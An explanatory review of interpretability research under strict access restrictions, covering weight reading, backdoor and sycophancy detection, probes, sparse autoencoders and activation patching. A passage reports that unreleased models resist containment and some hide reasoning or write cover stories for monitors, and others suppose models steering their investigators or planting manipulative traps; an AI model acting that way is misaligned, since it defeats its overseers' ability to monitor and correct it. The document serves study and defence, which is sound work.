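# What Interpretability Research Remains Possible Under Strict Access Restrictions

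## Restricted study: what is limited and why

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain which of a trained model's internal numbers carry which information, and how the model computes its answers from them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal structures and their causal roles in the computation. Researchers can usually use a model without restriction. They prompt it, let it write, read the answer, and run it again with a better question. A developer might judge a model too dangerous for some or all of these steps but still want to know what it has learned. How much research remains possible then depends on which steps the developer rules out.

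### Why study a model and not use it

One reason is to learn about the world. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) described an idea called microscope AI on behalf of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in every area.) The plan is to train a predictive model on a large body of data, use interpretability tools to find out what it has learned, and then let people or an automated process act on the findings. The model itself takes no actions. Olah compared this with Google Translate. Most people want its translations, but a microscope would give access to all the linguistic knowledge that the system must contain in order to translate. Olah credited the name to Nick Cammarata.

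Olah did not have high hopes for microscope AI. He thought that agents, which act in the world directly, would probably outcompete microscopes, and he ranked the idea last of four uses for interpretability. Hubinger added that people might stick with microscopes for quite some time if the tools were very good and the leading AI coalition had a long lead over the next. Attempts at the method include *Glyph* (2026), which looks for nameable medical concepts in a model of clinical data.

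Olah ranked auditing first. It is the other reason to study a model one does not mean to use, and its aim is to find out whether something is wrong with the model and, ideally, what. His team practised with a game in which one researcher altered a network, for example so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher then had to identify the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the cases the network got wrong. The ban on looking at those cases was already an access restriction, though only as part of a game.

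On 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their employers can safely release the strongest internal models. Her sources, who number more than two dozen, described models that are difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some that hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people monitoring it. These models are also worth learning from. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. According to Mills, people inside and outside the companies are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

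Restricting a model to internal use is a weaker precaution than it sounds. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers how it uses models itself. Three months earlier, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) described a model that Anthropic had no plans to release and that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Danger may not be the reason Anthropic held it back, since the company called it one of many exploratory versions that it trains and never intends to release. A developer could instead keep a model and let people examine it under rules that forbid ordinary use, an arrangement between heavy internal use and not training the model at all.

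### From weights to text

Following one prediction shows what such rules could forbid. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation", which a model might handle as "com", "put" and "ation". The model's weights are fixed numbers, set in training, that determine what it computes when it runs.

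Now give the model the words "The capital of France is". The computer looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through the model's layers, one layer after another. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and transforms the result, mostly by multiplying it by weights. The intermediate numbers along the way are the activations. They differ for every input, while the weights stay the same, and they vanish after the run unless someone saves them. The last layer yields one score, called a logit, for each token in the model's vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

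pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the person running the model sets. If the vocabulary held only "Paris", "a" and "Lyon", with scores of 3, 2 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 would be about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. At 0.5 they would be about 88%, 12% and 0.2%, so a lower temperature favours the highest-scoring token. The computation from input to probabilities is one forward pass, and it outputs a table of probabilities rather than text.

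Generating text with a language model requires a loop. A program draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the input and runs the model again on the longer input. A 500-token answer takes about 500 rounds, and in every round after the first, the input includes tokens generated in earlier rounds. The loop is a few lines of ordinary code outside the model, so a developer can remove it and leave everything else in place. Researchers can then still do a fixed-text run (also called teacher forcing), in which they supply the complete text and record the activations and probabilities at each position.

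Researchers mostly search the activations for features, which are patterns that correspond to something a person can name, such as legal language or a mistake in code. A feature usually spreads over many activations, each of which usually takes part in many other features, so researchers can't identify features just by looking at the activations.

Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to split a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and to rebuild the original activations from those few. They train it on many saved activations, then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

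### Four restrictions and a limiting case

Under a ban on text generation, researchers may run the model on any text they supply and record whatever it computes, including next-token probabilities, but they may not feed a token chosen from those probabilities back in as input. A researcher who adds the most likely next word to the prompt and runs the model again is generating text by hand, which the ban also covers. The ban is meant to stop the model from doing harmful things, such as writing malware, working through a long plan, or issuing commands to software that carries them out. Researchers may therefore run the model over a published virology paper to record which features are active in each sentence, but they may not have it write the paper's next paragraph.

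Adaptive querying means choosing the next query based on earlier results. A ban on it requires researchers to write down every input, and every change they plan to make to the activations, before the first run. The ban guards against the model influencing its own investigation. If each answer shapes the next question, a model that can tell it is being studied can steer the researchers, and a researcher quoted by Mills expects that models smarter than people will manage to trick them. The ban also makes it harder for a dishonest researcher to extract something dangerous step by step. A team may run 10,000 prompts from a list fixed in advance and then spend a year analysing the saved activations, since this sends nothing to the model. But if the team notices an odd feature on prompt 40, it may not write ten new prompts to find out what activates it. The ban also covers search programs that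 choose each input based on the previous result, even if no one sees the results during the search.

A query budget caps the number of queries, where a query is one request to run the model on one input, whether or not it produces text. The main purpose is to prevent copying. Bucknall and Trager point to model imitation, in which someone cheaply gives a weaker model some of a stronger one's abilities by training it on many of the stronger model's outputs. A budget also keeps people from quietly using a study to get large amounts of other work out of the model. With 1,000 queries, researchers could compare the activations on 500 true sentences with those on 500 false ones, but they could not do thorough activation patching, which replaces some activations with those from another run to see what they cause. In a model with 80 layers, patching every layer at every position of a single 50-token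 prompt takes 4,000 runs. If the model may also generate text, the budget needs to limit output length too, because one query can return anything from a word to a book.

The fourth restriction lets the model generate output but stops people from seeing it raw, meaning exactly as the model produced it, before any filter, score or summary. Only programs may handle the raw output, and people see what the programs report. The output might contain dangerous information, such as instructions for making a pathogen, or it might influence whoever reads it, since experiments have found that models can be very persuasive. For example, a program may mark the model's answers to 5,000 exam questions and report that 91% were right, but nobody may read the other 9% to see what went wrong. The rule technically allows people to read a second language model's summary of the output, though the summary could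 keep much of what made the original dangerous.

The strictest restriction, beyond the previous four, is that nobody runs the model after training ends. Researchers may still multiply weight matrices to find a virtual weight, the direct effect of one feature or token on another. They may not run a forward pass, even on harmless text, and they cannot train a sparse autoencoder unless someone saved activations during training. This restriction treats the computation itself as the harm. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes a definition from Anthropic's August 2026 report under which misalignment is a property of a particular computation. By that definition, scheming inside one forward pass counts as misalignment even when the output looks benign. Even a run on fixed text would then give a misaligned model at least a slight opportunity to scheme, and the only way to remove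 it would be never to run the model.

Rules about studying a model after training cannot undo what happened during training, when the model runs an enormous number of times. Commenters on Hubinger's essay raised this problem. Ofer argued that a microscope differs from other models only in how people use it after training, so the training procedure must itself be safe. Steven Byrnes had half-jokingly proposed training a model under encryption in an underground bunker, cutting the power, digging the computer up and inspecting what it had learned. This might protect people from the model's actions, but he thought an ambitious misaligned system could still leave manipulative traps on the hard drive for the inspectors to find.

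### Why access levels do not settle the matter

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access to a model into three depths in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, evaluators can query the model and examine its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as logits and some activations, and lets evaluators fine-tune the model (train it further) on their own data. White-box access provides all the activations and the gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust the weights) and allows fine-tuning towards any objective. Charnock and colleagues combine these depths with the amount of background information to define three access levels, AL1 to AL3.

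Each level of access in the scheme includes the levels below it, and the lowest already allows prompting the model and reading its answers. That suits the scheme's purpose, which is to help outsiders test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. The security risks that Charnock and colleagues weigh come from people. An evaluator might infer the model's size from its probabilities, recover some of its weights, or use a version without refusals to plan a cyberattack. Much of what the four restrictions guard against comes from the model itself. A researcher may have all the weights, on a machine in a locked room, and still not be allowed to let the model write one sentence. Her access doesn't fit the scheme, in which anyone with the weights can also prompt the model and read its answers.

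Time is the only part of the scheme that bears on how many queries an evaluator can make. Charnock and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A deadline like that limits the number of queries only incidentally, and a fast enough script gets around it.

Bucknall and Trager offer a finer division that suits restricted study better. They list separate permissions for sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying those internals, and having information about it, such as its training data. A researcher can use some of these permissions without the others. For example, she can switch off part of a model without knowing the values it held, or train a probe (a simple classifier that reads one property from activations) on activations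 she never sees. The division covers which operations someone may perform, but not how many times, in what order, or who reads the result.

### What researchers used when they could choose

The same study gives a baseline for ordinary practice, though an old one. In April 2023 Bucknall and Trager gathered 66 AI safety papers, of which 30 came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture, and the other 36 cited those. They recorded how each paper's researchers had accessed the models they studied. Some used a model their own organisation had built, some used an open-source model, and some used an API, which lets outside software send prompts to a developer's model and receive answers.

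| Research area | Papers | Own organisation's model | API | Open-source model | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 19 | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 25 | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Robustness | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 66 | 32 | 6 | 22 | 6 |

None of the 25 interpretability papers relied only on APIs, which at the time gave no access to a model's internals. Almost all of the 66 papers sampled from a model, and almost three quarters of the alignment papers fine-tuned one. The interpretability papers inspected and modified internals more often than the others did, and they studied activations slightly more often than other parts of the model.

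The figure for sampling probably overstates how much of this work needed generated text. Bucknall and Trager define basic sampling as receiving output from a model in response to prompts, and they treat it as the minimum level of access. A paper whose researchers ran a model over fixed sentences and recorded its predictions could well count as sampling, even though a ban on text generation would not have prevented that work. However, one of the 12 researchers they interviewed said that "all the techniques are based on activations", and activations require a forward pass. If that is right, a developer who refused to run the model at all would have prevented most of the interpretability research of 2023.

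## Reading the weights without running the model

If nobody may run a model after training, researchers still have all its weights and a description of how its layers fit together. They may multiply the weight matrices, subtract one version's weights from another's, or use another program, including a different language model, to look for patterns in the weights.

A ban on running the model needs a precise definition, because a forward pass is itself mostly multiplication by weights. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) is a benchmark of how well language models work on the weights of other networks. Its software traces every operation on the weights and flags chains of operations that amount to a forward pass. A cap on computation would not work, since ordinary analysis of a large matrix can take more arithmetic than a forward pass. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026)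 uses a rule that is easier to state: the reader may multiply weights by weights, but may not push any input through a layer, not even random numbers. This still leaves borderline cases. For example, Kundu allowed multiplying the list of numbers that a model looks up for a token by the next matrix. That list is part of the model's weights, but the multiplication is also an early step of running the model on that token.

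### Multiplying the matrices

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep one list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every component reads from that list and adds its result back. Multiplying one component's output matrix by a later component's input matrix gives the virtual weights between the two.

Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, are best suited to this kind of analysis. A head's query and key matrices determine which tokens it attends to. When a token with residual stream x attends to an earlier token with residual stream y, the attention score is xᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)y, up to a constant. The value and output matrices determine what the head copies from the earlier token, which is (W_O W_V)y. The products in brackets contain only weights, so anyone with the weights file can compute them.

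Take a head in a toy model whose residual stream has just two numbers. With a semicolon between rows, its value and output matrices and their product are

W_V = [1, 1; 1, −1]

W_O = [1.5, 0.5; 1.5, −0.5]

W_O W_V = [2, 1; 1, 2]

Suppose the model stores "Paris" as (1, 1) and "Rome" as (1, −1). It scores "France" by adding the two numbers in the residual stream, and "Italy" by subtracting the second from the first. When the head attends to "Paris", it writes (3, 3), which adds 6 to the score of "France" and nothing to "Italy". When it attends to "Rome", it writes (1, −1), which adds 2 to "Italy" and nothing to "France". The four virtual weights are therefore 6, 0, 0 and 2. A researcher can see from these weights, without running the model, that the head links capitals to their countries.

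Nobody knows a real model's meaningful directions beforehand, but singular value decomposition finds candidates. It rewrites any matrix as a sum of pieces. Each piece takes the part of the input along one direction, stretches it by a factor (the singular value) and sends it out along one output direction. The toy matrix splits into a piece that triples anything along (1, 1) and a piece that leaves anything along (1, −1) unchanged. Researchers keep the pieces with the largest singular values and check which tokens lie close to their directions.

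A 2026 method called SITH analyzes the weights of CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in one shared space. It splits the value-output product of each attention head in CLIP's image half into singular directions, then describes each direction as a mix of a few named concepts. This naming is possible because CLIP places a word and a picture of the same thing close together. SITH needs no pictures, but someone still has to run CLIP's text half on a list of words to place them in the shared space.

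Multiplying weight matrices from different layers can show whether one attention head uses another's output. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. If the text contained A B earlier and now reaches A again, the head predicts B. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that marks each token with the identity of the token before it. If the earlier head's value-output product aligns with the later head's query-key product much more closely than random matrices would, the later head probably uses the earlier head's output.

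The method stalls at the MLP layers, which sit between the attention layers. An MLP layer multiplies its input by a matrix, bends the results with a simple function (one common choice replaces negative numbers with zero) and multiplies again. Which numbers become zero depends on the input, so no single matrix describes the layer. A bilinear layer avoids this. It multiplies the input x by two matrices and then multiplies the two results together, entry by entry, so that output k is

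(w_k · x)(v_k · x) = Σᵢⱼ w_kᵢ v_kⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

Every pair of inputs i and j now has one fixed coefficient, and researchers can break the table of coefficients into directions much as before. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues did so in 2024 for image classifiers and small language models. But a developer has to choose bilinear layers before training, so this method doesn't help with existing models that lack them.

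### Subtracting one version from another

Developers usually keep earlier versions of a model, and the difference between two versions can be easier to interpret than either version alone. Researchers can subtract each old weight matrix from the new one and apply singular value decomposition to the result. The largest components give the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights most. In *Watch the Weights* (2025), Zhong and Raghunathan found that these directions tend to match newly acquired behaviour, such as responding to a secret trigger.

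Researchers can find the directions from two files, without any data. Monitoring a model with them requires running it, because Zhong and Raghunathan detect the behaviour by measuring how strongly the activations point along each direction while the model processes a text. Under a full ban, researchers could still find the directions but could not use them to monitor the model.

Researchers could still run statistical tests on the difference between the original and fine-tuned weights. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) cites work that detects poisoned adapters (small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a model) from statistics such as their singular values. It also cites evidence that detectors built for known attacks do much worse on unfamiliar ones. Other work trains a model to describe how fine-tuning has changed it, but that method can't be used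 here because the altered model has to run to write the description.

### Training a reader

Weight space learning treats a model's weights as data from which another program can learn, whereas most research treats them as the end product of training, as Han, Wang and colleagues note in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026). Kabra and colleagues, for example, trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with three billion parameters, to answer questions about the weights of much smaller transformers. A learned layer converts each row of each weight matrix into a form that Qwen can process alongside the words of the question, with a tag for the matrix it came from.

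Kabra and colleagues trained the reader on about 4,400 tiny transformers, most of which they had altered in harmless ways, for example by scaling up attention matrices, switching off some neurons or adding noise. The training questions were about the effects of these changes, such as whether the value and output weights were unusually large. None of the training networks had a backdoor, which is a hidden rule that makes a network give an attacker's chosen answer when a trigger appears. The researchers wanted to know whether the reader would recognise backdoors anyway.

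The test used 50 clean networks and 50 with backdoors. The reader answered 13 questions about each one, and a program turned the answers into a suspicion score. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The reader's AUROC was 0.93 in a test with one standard type of backdoor and 0.81 in one that mixed four types. Within the mixture, its AUROC compares as follows with that of a hand-made statistic based on how large the value and output weights are and how concentrated their singular values are.

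| Type of backdoor | Trained reader | Hand-made statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: trigger is the first token | 0.889 | 0.927 |
| Standard, but trained to look normal to weight statistics | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| Trigger is the last token, so the signal largely bypasses attention | 0.744 | 0.516 |
| Standard, but with a training signal 50 times weaker | 0.774 | 0.445 |

The hand-made statistic does slightly better than the reader on the attack it suits, but no better than guessing on the two that leave a different or fainter trace. A developer who doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect would therefore prefer the reader. The reader is still unreliable, though. At the setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, it also flagged 20% of the clean networks, so if one network in 100 had a backdoor, about 95 of every 100 flagged networks would be clean. Flagging a network also doesn't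 reveal the trigger, because the reader detects a backdoor's side effects, not its mechanism.

The networks in these tests had about 2,000 parameters each. Kabra and colleagues expect that feeding in whole weight matrices will become impractical beyond a few million parameters, and they have not tested whether compressed weights would keep the telltale signs.

In an earlier phase of the study, a reader learned to do the multiplications in a tiny transformer's forward pass, given the weights and an input. With ordinary code joining the steps, it predicted the outputs of unfamiliar networks with 99% accuracy. But a program that computes a model's outputs from its weights is running the model, so a ban on forward passes would rule this method out. Kabra and colleagues expect that catching sophisticated backdoors will require a reader that carries out parts of the target's computation, which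 a strict ban would also forbid.

### Handing the weights to a general-purpose model

In November 2026 several groups tried the simpler method of printing a network's weights as text and asking a general-purpose language model what the network did. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) started the trend with *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. Given 17,253 weights and no tools, GPT-6 Astra answered with 99% confidence that the network played the video game Breakout. By Kundu's tally of their results, Astra correctly named all four games in the test and the shapes that three small image generators draw.

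Each game network took a 10 × 10 grid as input, and labels identified which numbers stood for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. This made the networks easier to read than they sound, because every weight in the first layer belonged to a known square and a known kind of object. If no object of that kind ever appears on a square, the weights there get no training signal and stay small. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) plotted the sizes of these weights with a few lines of code and thought that a person could recognise at least three of the four games from the pictures.

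In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) then trained networks on three games outside the original test. Astra recovered the layout every time but mostly missed the rules. For a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes and named the game, but wrongly described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it. The player actually has to stand there and choose the "do nothing" action. Such errors matter because an audit needs to establish what a network does with its inputs.

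Kundu's replication used Claude Opus 5.5 and removed the spatial layout of the inputs by using Atari networks that read 128 bytes of the console's memory. Kundu also wrote the grading rules before each experiment, repeated most questions three to five times per network, and slipped in untrained networks to test whether Claude would invent a purpose for them. Claude identified all 10 as untrained. It reliably named three of the four Atari games but never Ms. Pac-Man. Claude accurately found the bytes with unusually large weights, then recalled from published notes what those bytes hold, such as the position of the ball. Kundu counts only the first step as reading the weights. For Ms. Pac-Man, Claude also found the bytes that stood out but didn't recall any notes that matched them.

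The contrast is sharper in Kundu's test on three text models of about 7.1 million parameters each, one trained on Python code, one on Japanese in Roman letters, and one on English. Kundu removed the layers that connect the network to actual characters and let Claude analyse the remaining weights with Python, but not run the model. In all 15 runs, Claude's answer included the model's true copying head (its induction head), though it often named some weaker candidates too. To find the head, Claude computed the query-key and value-output products and tested which heads lined up across layers, although the prompt had not suggested this. When asked for the language, Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, which was right only for the English model. It had measured that the Python model used far more distinct characters than the others, but explained the difference away.

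Other answers also came from prior expectations. When Kundu padded four control networks to eight inputs and four actions, Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts, because that well-known task has the same number of each. When the padded size was ten inputs and five actions, Claude named another benchmark with those dimensions in 21 of 28 attempts. In the few attempts at this second size where Claude noticed unused inputs, it named the right task every time, so the weights did contain the information needed to identify the task.

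Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, moved labels around to distinguish the structure Claude found in the weights from its guesses. One network, an image classifier with about 127,000 parameters, had learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a public set of animal and vehicle pictures. When Ahmed rearranged the network's outputs, Claude still found which outputs belonged together, but it named the classes in the dataset's usual order, and every pair it interpreted was wrong. When Ahmed scrambled the weights completely, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10. These results come mostly from single runs, but they fit Kundu's. They also point to a problem for anyone studying a new and dangerous model, because what matters most in that model is unlikely to resemble a public benchmark.

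Auditing matters most here, and the results are mixed. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two language models with 190 million parameters, with no way to run code, and told it that one was poisoned. The poisoned model wrote gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra picked the right model in all 10 runs when the poison had been present throughout training, but in only 7 of 10 when it came in a final round of fine-tuning. Seven is too few to rule out luck. In a separate test with pairs of adapters, Astra identified the malicious one in 23 of 32 cases.

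It never found the keyword or described the bad behaviour. In the 10 successful runs, it noticed that some very rare tokens had been active in training and mistook them for the trigger. These tokens probably came from the gibberish, which draws on the whole vocabulary.

Kundu tested for sycophancy, here the habit of repeating whatever answer the user suggests, in three pairs of models with 270 million parameters. Claude picked the sycophantic model in all six runs, whereas Astra had failed all four attempts in the original study. Kundu had supplied the vocabulary and the table of token vectors, which let Claude calculate how strongly each head copies answer letters such as A or B. Claude also named the same head in both runs on each pair, so the six successes are better counted as three. Three correct guesses in a row would happen by chance one time in eight.

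In all these audits, the language model chose between two candidates. A developer with one suspicious model may have no clean version to compare it with.

A network whose weights were written directly, without training, turned out to be completely readable. Astra can write the weights of a Breakout player this way, and Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude to each translate one such network back into Python without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. But Astra had in effect written a program in the form of weights, and only 815 of the 20,486 weights were non-zero. In a trained network, nearly all weights are non-zero, and many of the connections mean nothing.

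### Large connections that do nothing useful

The toy head that links "Paris" to "France" shows how this happens. Suppose the model also has to store "Oslo". The residual stream has only two numbers, so the model stores "Oslo" as (1, 0), which overlaps with both other cities. When the head attends to "Oslo", it writes (2, 1), which adds 3 to the score of "France" and 1 to the score of "Italy". This accidental link from "Oslo" to "France" is stronger than the useful link from "Rome" to "Italy", which adds only 2. Training may leave the accidental link in place if other parts of the model outweigh its effect.

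This crowding occurs throughout real models, because they have many more features than the residual stream has numbers. Virtual weights that are useless or harmful as a result are called interference weights. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic studied them in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 numbers. When they wrote out every direct connection between its tokens, positions, features and output scores, they got about 331 million virtual weights.

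One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct connection from "IN" to an output token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

Turner and colleagues gave virtual weights two scores. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, which they estimate as

½ · E[Var_p(a)]

Here a is what the weight adds to each token's score, Var_p is the variance of those additions under the model's token probabilities p, and E is the average over a large body of text. Suppose a weight adds 2 to the score of a single token. If the model gives that token a probability of 50%, the weight's effectiveness is 0.5. If the probability is 0.01%, its effectiveness is about 0.0002, which is 2,500 times smaller. The weight is the same size in both cases, and researchers have to run the model to get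 the probability. A weight's helpfulness is how much the model's average prediction error rises when researchers remove the weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

A weight's size was a poor guide to either score. The "utions" connection was about a thousand times less effective than the best connections from the same token, and helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Sometimes the largest weights were the right ones, as with a feature for Chinese text whose strongest connections were to pieces of Chinese characters. A person can guess which of these lists to trust, because "INutions" looks wrong and Chinese characters after Chinese text look right, but only if they already know what the model should have learned. This kind of guess fails for discoveries, which are the goal of microscope AI, and for hidden behaviour that nobody expects.

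To sort the connections properly, Turner and colleagues estimated their effectiveness over about 537 million tokens, more than five times as many as the model had trained on. They found the features by training a small network on the model's activations. Using the scores, they could remove the least effective 85% of virtual weights with a modest loss of accuracy, but about 50 million remained. They think a sparser description would need different units, and that a better score would not help much. They also note that their scores do not scale well to frontier models. Before switching the model off, a developer who foresees a ban could at least collect statistics of this kind that take less computation, such as how often two features are active together.

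Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original, without assuming that the existing matrices or neurons are the natural parts. Goodfire, an interpretability company, published a version in 2026. The weights alone don't determine the split, because many sets of components add up to the same network. According to Turner and colleagues, the method favors sets in which each component is simple and only a few matter for any given input. To find out which ones matter, researchers switch components off and watch what changes, which requires both inputs and forward passes. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference to appear when researchers multiply such components together across layers.

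### Which questions weights answer today

How much a model can learn from reading weights depends heavily on how specific the question is. *WeightBench* has ten reading tasks that allow no forward passes, such as finding induction heads or working out what a model learned from fine-tuning. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.928 on these tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.744 and DeepSeek v4-flash scored 0.470, with only one or two attempts per task. Another set of tasks involved determining whether a network lacks a skill or has it but is blocked from using it, which is what a developer worried about hidden abilities would most want to know. The Claude models scored about 0.5 on these, no better than guessing, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.260.

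| Question | Network | Result from weights alone |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone trained this network? | about 1,500 to 28,000 parameters | Right for 10 of 10 untrained networks (Kundu) |
| Which Atari game does it play? | 13,586 parameters | 3 of 4 games (Kundu) |
| Does it have a backdoor? | about 2,000 parameters | AUROC 0.81 to 0.93 (Kabra and colleagues) |
| Which heads copy earlier text? | 7.1 million parameters | True head named in 15 of 15 runs (Kundu) |
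| Which of two models is the bad one? | 190 to 270 million parameters | From chance level to 10 of 10, depending on the change (Goworek and colleagues, Kundu) |
| What is the trigger, and what does it do? | 190 million parameters | Never found (Goworek and colleagues) |

Running a model just a few times can make the answers more specific. In a second phase of the sycophancy test, Kundu let Claude run the models on short texts of its own and see only which parts of the text each attention head attended to. Claude used between two and four of its 15 permitted calls. It again picked the right model in all six runs, and its average confidence rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Kundu checked the heads it now named as responsible on 200 new prompts, and every time they attended far more to the user's suggestion in the sycophantic model than in the honest one. None of the heads Claude had named from the weights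 alone passed this check, but those claims were about what a head copies, which a test of attention can't confirm.

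## Running the model only on fixed text

Kundu let Claude run short texts through the sycophantic models and see where each head attended. The models wrote nothing during these runs, so a ban on text generation would have allowed them all. A single fixed-text run over a 1,000-token document also yields activations in every layer at all 1,000 positions. The ban would also allow researchers to work backwards through the layers to get gradients, which measure how much a small change in any activation would change a chosen output.

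### Looking for one property

Researchers who want to know whether a model keeps track of some property, such as whether a statement is true, usually start with a probe. They run the model over, say, 500 true statements and 500 false ones, and save the activations x from one layer at the last token of each. Training then adjusts a list of weights w and a constant b until

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

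comes out near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. From then on, a new text goes in and a single number comes out. Researchers can even skip the training and use the difference between the two groups' average activations as w. If the true statements average (3, 1) and the false ones (1, 1), the difference is (2, 0), so the probe ignores the second number. Either kind of probe can latch onto the wrong thing. If the false statements happen to be longer, it may be measuring length.

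A lens needs no labelled examples. The simplest one, the logit lens, takes activations from a middle layer and multiplies them by the matrix that normally turns the last layer's activations into token scores. This produces a ranked list of tokens, though often a poor one in early layers, because the skipped layers would have transformed the activations further. The Jacobian lens corrects for the skipped layers with gradients averaged over many positions in a body of text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found in *Circuits Updates* (2026) that some positions contribute noisy gradients that spoil the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, fits a separate correction to each group, and learns weights that mostly discard the bad groups. It detects the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original Jacobian lens.

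Anthropic now wants to read activations for everyday safety work. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a shift from the team's long-term programme of fully explaining a network's mechanisms to work that could help immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This trend makes it harder to monitor models by reading their output. It matters less for restricted study, because a model that is only reading can still work out anything it can work out inside a forward pass.

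### Splitting activations into features

A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is supposed to produce the list of things worth looking for. It takes an activation x from a saved collection and computes

f = max(0, W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

where f holds the strengths of the features, often many thousands of them, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term punishes bad copies and the second puts a price on every active feature, so a larger λ gives shorter lists. People or a separate language model can name the features, so the model under study never writes anything.

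A transcoder has the same form but learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. This avoids the obstacle that stopped weight-reading at those layers, because each transcoder feature reads from one fixed direction and writes to another. In the forum post *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) replaced both the MLP and the attention parts of GPT-2, a small early language model, with transcoders. Roughly 10 to 20 features are active per token in the transcoders that handle queries and keys.

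Running text through the model also helps spot interference weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports that many pairs of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku have a virtual weight between them but are never active together across millions of tokens.

### Swapping activations between two runs

The presence of information in an activation doesn't prove that the model uses it. Activation patching tests this. Researchers run the model on two texts that differ in one detail and save the activations from the first. Then they run the second text again, overwriting one of its activations with the saved one. They measure the effect as

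E = (D_patched − D_second) / (D_first − D_second)

where D is the gap between the scores of two candidate next tokens. If E is 0, the patch did nothing. If E is 1, it brought back the first text's answer completely.

Take "The capital of France is" as the first text and "The capital of Italy is" as the second, and let D be the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". Suppose D is 4 for France and −3 for Italy, and that four patches give these results:

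| Activation copied from the France run | D after the patch | E |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, at the country's name | 3.3 | 0.90 |
| Layer 5, at "is" | −2.3 | 0.10 |
| Layer 25, at the country's name | −2.65 | 0.05 |
| Layer 25, at "is" | 3.65 | 0.95 |

In the early layer, the information that determines the answer is at the country's name. By layer 25 it has moved to the last word, so some attention heads in between must have carried it there, and a researcher would look for them in the next round of patching. Programs can automate this search, though they usually choose each patch based on earlier results. A low E is weaker evidence than a high one, because another part of the model may hold the same information and compensate for the patch.

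Each of these runs stops after producing scores for one next token, and the researcher supplied every word that went in.

### Drawing the whole path at once

Patching one activation at a time is slow. An attribution graph estimates the effects of many features together, from one text and one chosen output token. Researchers express the activations as features, hold the attention patterns fixed, and use gradients to compute how much each active feature s contributes directly to each later feature or output score t:

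contribution of s to t = a_s · ∂t/∂a_s

Here a_s is the strength of feature s. The graph has an arrow for each large contribution and omits the small ones. An inactive feature has a strength of zero and contributes nothing, so most interference weights disappear from the graph. But the graph explains only one token in one text, and the model may reach the same answer by a different route in other texts.

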